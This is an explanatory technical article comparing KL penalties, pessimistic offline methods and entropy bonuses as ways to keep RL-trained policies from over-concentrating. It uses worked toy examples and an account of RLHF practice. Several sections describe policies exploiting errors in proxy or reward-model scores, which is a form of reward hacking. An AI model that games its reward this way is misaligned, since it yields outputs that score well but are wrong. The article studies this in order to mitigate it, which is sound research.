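# KL-regularised, conservative and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning compared as ways to stop policies over-concentrating

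## What over-concentration is and why reinforcement learning produces it

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

Over-concentration means putting too much probability on too few actions. Reinforcement learning can produce it because, with enough training, a policy tends to put nearly all of its probability on whatever scores highest. This is appropriate when the score is accurate and one action is best, but it does harm when the score is wrong, or when several answers are equally good and the policy drops all but one. Three families of method counteract it. KL regularisation penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, conservative methods assign low values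 to actions on which data are scarce, and maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for randomness.

### The basic quantities

A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation, or state, $s$. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, though it is often simpler to treat a whole answer as one action. For a single decision, expected reward is the average of the rewards $r(a)$, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

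$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$$

When one decision leads to another, the worth of an action depends on what follows it. The value function

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

is the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, where the discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, an action that earns nothing now and 1 on the next step, and nothing after that, has a value of 0.9.

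Two further quantities describe the shape of a policy. Entropy,

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one action has all the probability, and it peaks at $\log n$ when $n$ actions share it equally. The KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is zero only when the two are identical.

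*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a toy numerical example. A model can give five answers. The first three are correct and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The table compares the reference policy with two policies that are always correct. The entropy and KL figures follow from the formulas, using natural logarithms.

| Policy | Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Expected reward | Entropy | KL from reference |
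|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Correct answers in their original proportions | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Answer 1 only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.30 |

KL is not symmetric, and the direction matters. The formula above, usually called reverse KL in this setting, averages over the trained policy's choices. Forward KL swaps the two policies and averages over the reference's choices. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and training eliminates one of them. Reverse KL rises only to $\log 2$, about 0.69. Forward KL goes to infinity, because the reference still gives half its probability to an answer the trained policy never produces. So a reverse KL penalty, the kind most common in language-model training, stays finite even when the policy drops a good answer altogether.

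### Why a single action can always reach the maximum

Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving probability $\varepsilon$ from action $b$ to action $a$ changes expected reward by $\varepsilon\,(r(a)-r(b))$, however much probability $a$ already has. If $a$ scores 1.00 and $b$ scores 0.99, every such transfer adds $0.01\,\varepsilon$, so expected reward is highest when $b$ has no probability left.

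A policy's expected reward is an average of the rewards of its actions, so it cannot exceed $\max_a r(a)$. A deterministic policy that always takes a top-scoring action achieves this maximum, as does any mixture of actions tied for the top. The same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions in a standard Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Taking the highest-valued action in each state never lowers the return. Q-learning builds this in by defining its policy as the action with the largest estimated Q.

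In Dymetman's example, the policies in the second and third rows of the table both score 1.00. One keeps three correct answers and the other keeps one, but expected reward has no term that distinguishes them.

A flat objective only permits collapse, of course; it doesn't say that training will end up there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, supply a reason why it might. They study a policy that picks one outcome at a time and improves by exact gradient ascent on expected reward, with a softmax converting adjustable scores into probabilities. Write $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$, and $A_i$ for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then

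$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j.$$

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so outcomes that are already common gain fastest. In the five-answer case, the average reward starts at 0.50 and every correct answer has an advantage of 0.50. The gap between answer 2 and answer 1 grows at a rate of $0.22\times0.5-0.10\times0.5=0.06$, although both earn the same reward.

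Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting divergence as exponential, which seems too strong for tied answers. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, the advantage of every correct answer shrinks towards zero, and the drift slows down. Under the equation, the leading answer in this example still crowds out the others eventually, but the ratio between them grows as a power of training time. They also claim that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties "as long as the objective remains expected return". But an objective that includes either term is no longer expected return, so the theorem covers only unregularised training.

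### Why a maximum over noisy estimates is too high

Errors in the estimated rewards and values make the damage from linearity worse, because choosing the largest of several estimates favours those that happen to be too high.

Take two actions that are both worth 0, and suppose each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. The larger of the two, though, is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. More generally, for any set of unbiased estimates $\hat Q(a)$,

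$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(a)\right]\ge \max_a Q(a).$$

The gap widens with the number of candidates. For independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 10 averages about 1.5 and the largest of 100 about 2.5. (A language model chooses among vastly more responses than that, but its errors on similar responses are correlated, so these figures don't transfer directly.)

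The inflated estimate matters mainly because it often leads the policy to choose the wrong action. Suppose one familiar action is worth exactly 1.0 and has been measured perfectly, while ten rarely tried actions are worth 0.5 each, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 82% of the time, at least one of the ten will look better than the familiar action. A policy that follows the highest estimate will then choose one of them and get only half the attainable reward.

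A system that keeps interacting with its environment can partly correct an overrated action, because it tries the action and collects data that lower the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, so it gets no such correction. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace its central difficulty to a mismatch between policies. The estimates come from data collected by one policy, the behaviour policy, but the algorithm applies them to a different policy, which it selected for its high estimated return.

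The severity of the mismatch depends on coverage, the degree to which the data include the actions that a given policy would take. A common measure for a single decision is $\max_a \pi(a)/\mu(a)$, the largest ratio of the given policy's probability for an action to that of the behaviour policy $\mu$. If the reference policy in the table had produced the data, the ratio would be 2 for the policy that keeps all three correct answers and 10 for the policy that gives only answer 1. The ratio is infinite for a policy that takes an action absent from the data. Theorists distinguish single-policy coverage, where the ratio is bounded for one good policy, from all-policy coverage, where it is bounded for every policy the algorithm might consider. All-policy coverage is far more demanding because a single unsampled action is enough to violate it.

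For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning can select for its errors in the same way. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the resulting failures: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly incorrect answer.

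### Two harms that come apart

Over-concentration takes two forms. In exploitation of errors, or overoptimisation, the policy moves to actions whose reward or value is overestimated, so true quality falls while the estimate rises. In loss of diversity, or mode collapse, the policy keeps one or a few good answers and drops others that are just as good. Entropy falls in both cases, which may be why people so often treat them as one problem, but a method can fix either one without fixing the other.

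The simplest way to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors is to replace the learned reward model with a program that verifies the final answer and makes no mistakes. Diversity can still vanish, because always giving answer 1 earns the maximum reward. Dymetman cites growing evidence of this in language models trained on such rewards: the chance that one sampled answer is correct goes up, while the chance that at least one of many samples is correct goes down, sometimes below that of the original model.

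A KL penalty does not necessarily fix this. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL during language-model training under penalties of increasing strength. A stronger penalty on reverse KL sharply reduced it, but forward KL fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately large. The paper interprets this as the policy staying close to the reference on the reasoning paths it kept while discarding other useful ones. That fits the two-answer arithmetic above, but forward KL also rises when a policy abandons bad answers, so on its own it is an imperfect measure of the loss of good ones.

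The opposite case is a method that preserves diversity but doesn't otherwise restrain the policy from pursuing reward. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes have. For non-negative rewards, the policy can then settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on rewards, put most of its probability on a single region even with an entropy bonus. The modified version found all four, and its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the advantage was much smaller, with distances of 0.00037 and 0.00052.

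Making probability proportional to reward does not correct errors in the reward. If a broken grader in the five-answer example awards 4 points to answer 4, which is wrong, and 1 point to each of the three correct answers, answer 4 gets a probability of 4/7 and each correct answer gets 1/7. The correct answers remain equally likely, so no diversity is lost among them. However, the average score rises from 1.50 under the reference policy to 2.71, while the true rate of correct answers falls from 50% to 43%. Spreading the probability still limits the damage, because plain maximisation would give answer 4 every time.

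### Where the three families came from

Maximum-entropy methods grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to infer the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. Many distributions over routes fit the records, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference beyond what the records require. Under this distribution, routes with equal reward have equal probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a worst-case justification: this choice minimises expected log loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. The KL penalty comes from control theory, where it was first attractive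 because it simplified computation. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, penalised a controller for the KL divergence between the transitions it produced and those the system would make without control. With this penalty, a change of variable makes the Bellman equation, which defines optimal values recursively, linear and therefore much easier to solve. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, later presented maximum-entropy methods and KL control as one framework, in which ordinary reinforcement learning is the limiting case as rewards grow without bound.

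*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used KL control to fine-tune sequence models. They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to make a second network follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. They did the same with strings that encode molecules. They were concerned with both harms, since they distrusted hand-written rewards and wanted varied samples. Conservative methods address the problem of learning from fixed datasets. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment records, where a half-trained policy cannot be tried on patients to find out whether its estimates are too high. The families overlapped from early on, however. Jaques and colleagues cite G-learning, a 2015 method that countered overestimated Q-values by penalising divergence from a uniform policy, which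 is equivalent to an entropy bonus.

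## The shared objective and what each penalty assumes

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus each add a curved term to the linear objective of expected reward, so the best policy is a mixture of actions. Pessimism lowers some of the rewards but keeps the objective linear.

Suppose a model can give four answers, A, B, C and D. The proxy reward is accurate for A, B and C, but it is highest for D, a wrong answer that the reference policy rarely gives.

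| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference policy has an average proxy reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.90. A policy trained only on the proxy reward would end up always answering D, which has a true reward of 0. An ideal policy would give both A and B as answers and never C or D.

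### The target distribution

Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy that achieves the maximum is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective. The reference policy cancels out, leaving

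$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta\log Z$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

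Maximising the regularised objective is therefore the same as matching a fixed target distribution. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, and the target as the posterior. On this view, β determines how much evidence one point of reward provides. An extra point multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.25, and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

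For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this ratio that answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions whatever the value of β, because the exponential is 1. They also conclude that when the rewards differ, the probability of the higher-reward answer relative to the other grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards.

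In the four-answer example, A and B earn the same reward, so A stays exactly twice as likely as B. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a similar result in a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate blocks of actions earned the same reward and GRPO kept both at every positive β. When rewards tie exactly, any positive β fixes the proportions at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about the objective in this case when they write that a KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, although tuning does matter when rewards differ.

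D earns one point more than A, but A is 60 times as likely under the reference policy. D becomes more likely than A under the KL-regularised policy when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 60, which means β must be below about 0.24.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| KL, β = 1 | 62.5% | 31.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
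| KL, β = 0.25 | 41.4% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | <0.1% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises to a peak of 0.9375 when β is about 0.91 and then falls. Up to that peak, the gain from eliminating C outweighs the loss from D. By β = 0.46 the true reward is back to the reference policy's 0.90, and any weaker penalty makes the trained policy worse than the reference policy.

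The formula also implies that every answer with nonzero probability under the reference policy has nonzero probability under the target. Juneja and colleagues conclude from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion seems far too strong, because at β = 0.1 all four answers have nonzero probability, but A, B and C together have only 0.4%.

With sequences of decisions, the formula applies in every state, with a long-run value $Q$ in place of the immediate reward:

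$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Q$ includes the KL penalties on later steps. $V$ is a softened maximum that lies between the reference policy's average $Q$ and the largest $Q$. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks towards zero.

### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference

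Let $U$ be the uniform policy, which gives each of $n$ actions a probability of $1/n$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)=\log n-H(\pi)$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)]+\alpha H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)+\alpha\log n.$$

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. An entropy bonus with temperature α therefore has the same optimum as a KL penalty of strength α towards the uniform policy. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$.

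The relationship also works in the other direction. For any reference policy,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)].$$

A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for each answer. At β = 1, the extra reward changes the proxy rewards from 1, 1, 0 and 2 to 0.49, −0.20, −2.41 and −2.61, so D goes from the highest reward to the lowest.

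An entropy bonus makes no such adjustment. With α = 1, its target gives D 53%, A and B about 20% each, and C 7%. The true reward is 0.39, less than half of what the reference policy achieved without any training. If $x=e^{1/\alpha}$, the true reward is $2x/(1+x)^2$, which is below 0.5 at every finite temperature and approaches 0.5, the reward from random guessing, as α increases.

The entropy bonus has the advantage of treating the two correct answers, A and B, equally, with a 1:1 ratio. The KL penalty keeps them at 2:1 because the reference policy had them at 2:1, even though the rewards don't favour A. The reference policy's preferences therefore help to suppress D, but they also preserve an arbitrary imbalance between two good answers.

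*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, so training can use both. I'll write ω for the weight on $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and α for the weight on entropy.

The target distribution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\omega/\alpha}\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. Setting ω = α gives the KL penalty, and ω = 0 gives the entropy bonus. In the four-answer example, with α = 1 and ω = 0.5, D has a probability of 16%, the ratio of A to B is 1.4:1, and the true reward is 0.78.

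### The penalty as insurance against reward errors

The objective has a second form, called the dual, which shows what kind of reward error the penalty protects against. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

$\Delta(a)$ is a possible error, the amount by which the proxy overstates the worth of answer $a$. A hypothetical adversary looks at the policy and then picks the errors that make the policy's score as low as possible. The second term penalises the adversary heavily for large errors, especially on answers that the reference policy gives often.

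The proof repeats the earlier algebra. For a given Δ, let $\pi_\Delta$ be the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\Delta).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\pi_\Delta=\pi$, where it equals the KL penalty. The worst-case error is therefore $\Delta(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$, up to a constant. The adversary lowers the reward for answers that training has made more likely and raises it for answers that training has made less likely.

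The dual leads to a guarantee. Because the right-hand side is a minimum, any particular Δ gives a value at least as high, including the proxy's actual error. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{true}}]\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{what training maximises}}\;-\;\underbrace{\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]}_{\text{deduction for errors}}.$$

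The deduction depends on the errors, the reference policy and β, but not on the trained policy. So for a fixed β, training raises a lower bound on the true reward, even though the errors are unknown. In the example, the only error is 2 points on D.

| β | Objective at its maximum | Deduction for errors | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
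| 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

The deduction rises sharply because of the exponential. If a single answer with reference probability $p$ is overstated by δ, the deduction is $\beta\log(1-p+p\,e^{\delta/\beta})$. This stays small until δ approaches $\beta\log(1/p)$, then increases by almost as much as δ does. For D, that threshold is 4.6 at β = 1, 1.15 at β = 0.25 and 0.46 at β = 0.1. The actual error of 2 is well below the first threshold and well above the other two. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the expectation can be infinite at every β, in which case the guarantee gives no finite bound.

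Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a version of this result for sequences of decisions and any concave objective. This includes the objective of soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, which they treat as having a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. (Their formula has an exponential minus 1 where the one above has a logarithm, but the two agree once the adversary can shift all the errors by a constant.) They also proved that the regularised policy is optimal for an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the worst-case reward.

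This last result is weaker than it sounds, because the worst-case reward for a KL-regularised optimum makes all the available actions equally good, as *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows. At β = 1 in the example, the adversary takes 1.04 points off D and 0.04 off each of A and B, and adds 0.96 to C, so every answer is worth 0.96. The regularised policy is optimal for that reward, but so is a policy that always answers D. The guarantee about true reward is therefore more useful.

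According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the errors that the penalty covers without any deduction are those for which $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]\le 1$. An error that only overstates rewards never meets this condition, so overstatements on some answers must be balanced by understatements on others. In the example, the expectation is 1.06 at β = 1, just over the limit, and the true reward of 0.94 falls just short of the objective's 0.96. They illustrated the same trade-off on a grid where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. Stronger regularisation covered larger changes but lowered the value of the objective.

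The guarantee does depend on the constant $\alpha\log n$ that separates an entropy bonus from a KL penalty. With α = 1, the entropy objective in the example reaches 2.63, which is more than the highest proxy reward, so it can't be used to estimate what the policy will earn. Subtracting $\log 4$ brings it down to 1.24. The uniform policy gives D a probability of 25% instead of 1%, so the deduction for D's error is 0.95 and the guaranteed true reward is only 0.29. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute some odd conclusions in earlier work, such as the suggestion that a stronger entropy bonus can make a policy less robust, to leaving out this constant.

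### Pessimism lowers the estimate itself

A pessimistic method deducts more from an answer's estimated reward when there are fewer data on it. A simple rule for a single decision is

$$\tilde r(a)=\hat r(a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n(a)}},$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of times that answer $a$ appears in the data. The square root is there because the average of $n$ independent measurements has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The method then picks the policy with the highest average $\tilde r$.

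Suppose the data consist of 100 answers in the reference policy's proportions, and λ = 1.5.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times in the data | 60 | 30 | 9 | 1 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deduction | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Pessimistic reward | 0.81 | 0.73 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

A has the highest pessimistic reward, so the policy always answers A. Its true reward is 1.00, which no setting of the KL penalty reaches in this example. The policy no longer exploits the error, but it has also lost all diversity. B has the same measured reward as A and disappears only because the data contain fewer examples of it.

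Pessimism also protects against a worst case, but over a different set of possible errors. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives a regulariser from a set of possible reward errors. The regulariser is the most that any error in the set could reduce the policy's expected reward. Applying this to pessimism explains the loss of diversity. If each answer's reward could be too high by up to its own deduction $b(a)$, the largest possible reduction is $\sum_a\pi(a)\,b(a)$. This is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a policy that always gives one answer can still be optimal. With a KL penalty, the worst-case error on an answer grows as the policy makes that answer more likely, which keeps the policy mixed.

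A KL penalty applies only when the policy departs from the reference, whereas a pessimistic deduction applies wherever data are limited. In the example, the deduction lowers even the reference policy's average reward by 0.26. Collecting 10,000 accurate labels for D would reduce the estimate for D to its true value of 0 and the deduction to 0.015. The KL penalty on D would stay the same because the reference policy would not change.

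Pessimism only narrowly rules out D. The deduction is just large enough to put D below A, and it doesn't cover the whole error, since D's pessimistic reward is 0.50 and its true reward is 0. With λ below about 1.15, or with two examples of D that both score 2, D would rank first and the policy would always give it.

Combining pessimism with a KL penalty works better here than using either one to excess. With the pessimistic rewards and β = 0.25, the target puts 73% of its probability on A, 27% on B and 0.4% on D, for a true reward of 0.996. Without pessimism, the same β put 38% on D.

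### What the methods take for granted

A KL penalty assumes that answers the reference policy rarely gives should be distrusted. That assumption is correct in the example, but if D were a rare, excellent answer really worth 2, the KL target with β = 1 would earn 0.99, the pessimistic policy 1.00 and the entropy-bonus policy 1.46. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the KL target does too, however large the answer's finite reward.

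Wang and colleagues identify a stronger assumption, that the reference policy is the maximum-entropy optimum for some earlier reward at the same temperature. If so, training with a KL penalty maximises the sum of the old and new rewards. They tested this by giving simulated robots an additional task. For a four-legged robot, the original policy scored 4,875 on both tasks together. KL-regularised training lowered this to 4,019, while using separate weights for the two parts of the penalty raised it to 5,568. For a hopping robot, both methods did worse than the original policy, scoring 3,864 and 4,401 against 5,134. They attribute the lower scores to the assumption failing, which is plausible, though the four-legged robot's scores had standard deviations of roughly 600 to 1,100 points.

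The reference policy also needs enough spread. If it and the learned policy are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, moving the average action by $d$ adds $d^2/2\sigma^2$ to the KL, so a tenth of the spread makes the KL for the same move 100 times as large. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by shrinking the spread of a reference policy while keeping its average actions fixed at ones that earned 60% of the best possible performance. The KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns fell or stalled.

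The target distribution is fixed only if the reference is. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a running average of the policy's own parameters as the reference. An extreme version shows the risk. Suppose the policy is trained to the optimum at β = 1, the result becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r}$, so $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round at β = 1/$k$. In the example, four rounds give D 38% and ten give it 99.6%. This risk was smaller for Zhang and Ba because they worked on mathematics and search-based question answering, where they regard the rewards as reliable. Together with a better estimate of the KL term, the moving reference raised a small model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%.

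An entropy bonus assumes that all actions are equally plausible before rewards are considered, so its target depends on how many bad actions there are. If we add 96 more wrong answers with a proxy reward of 0 to the example and keep α = 1, wrong answers other than D take 88% of the probability, and the true reward drops from 0.39 to 0.05. The target under a KL penalty would not change if the reference policy never gave those answers.

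Neither the KL target nor the entropy target depends on how many measurements each reward estimate is based on. A KL penalty treats answers that are rare under the reference policy as if their rewards were unreliable. This is reasonable when the reward model was trained on the reference policy's own answers, because rare answers then have few labels, but less reasonable when the labels came from elsewhere. Pessimism needs an explicit measure of uncertainty, and counting how often each answer appears rarely works for language models, because long answers hardly ever repeat. But pessimism needs good data on only one good answer, and can then ignore answers with little data.

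Both closed forms also describe the policy that exact optimisation reaches at convergence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that many training runs have no explicit KL penalty and that developers rarely train models to convergence. A policy may therefore stay near its starting point because training stopped early, an effect that β in the formula does not account for.

A KL penalty protects against an overstated reward on a single answer up to an error of roughly $\beta\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the answer's probability under the reference policy. This limit is higher for rarer answers but grows only logarithmically, so it doubles when $p$ falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Penalties based on the χ² divergence penalise large increases in probability much more heavily. For an entropy bonus over $n$ possible answers, the corresponding limit is $\alpha\log n$, whether the answer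 is ordinary or bizarre.

Pessimism assumes that the deductions are large enough to cover the errors, or at least to keep overrated answers below good ones. It also assumes that errors shrink as data accumulate, which is true of random noise but not of a consistent bias. Suppose labellers always overrate D because it sounds confident. After 100 labels the deduction is only 0.15, D's pessimistic reward is 1.85, and the policy gives D every time.

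## How the KL penalty works in training language models

In the four-answer example, we can calculate the target distribution with a few lines of arithmetic. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so developers approach the target by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model. The standard practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

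### The three stages of RLHF

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model to imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy for reinforcement learning and usually also the reference policy.

In the second stage, the model writes two or more answers to each prompt and people pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

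$$P(y_w \succ y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. An advantage of one point means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training code subtracts a penalty:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

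If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the deduction is 4.6β. If training has made an answer less likely, the deduction is negative, which increases the reward. The average deduction over answers sampled from the policy is β times the reverse KL, so maximising the average of $R$ is the same as maximising $J_\beta$. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far each update moves the policy.

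Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalised reward on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the results to the original model's output 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy among answers that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

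A second way to keep the reward model reliable was to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model during the run. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. On the style tasks, fresh labels made no clear difference.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL, written κ here, and adjusted β after each step:

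$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\left(1+\frac{u}{10}\right),\qquad u=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\kappa}-1.$$

The update rule for the penalty coefficient β limits $u$, the KL's relative distance from its target, to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 8 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural. At 12 nats the policy is 50% over the target, so the limit reduces $u$ from 0.5 to 0.2, and β rises by a tenth of that, or 2%. At 7 nats $u$ is −0.125, and β falls by 1.25%. Because β can change by at most 2% per step, doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

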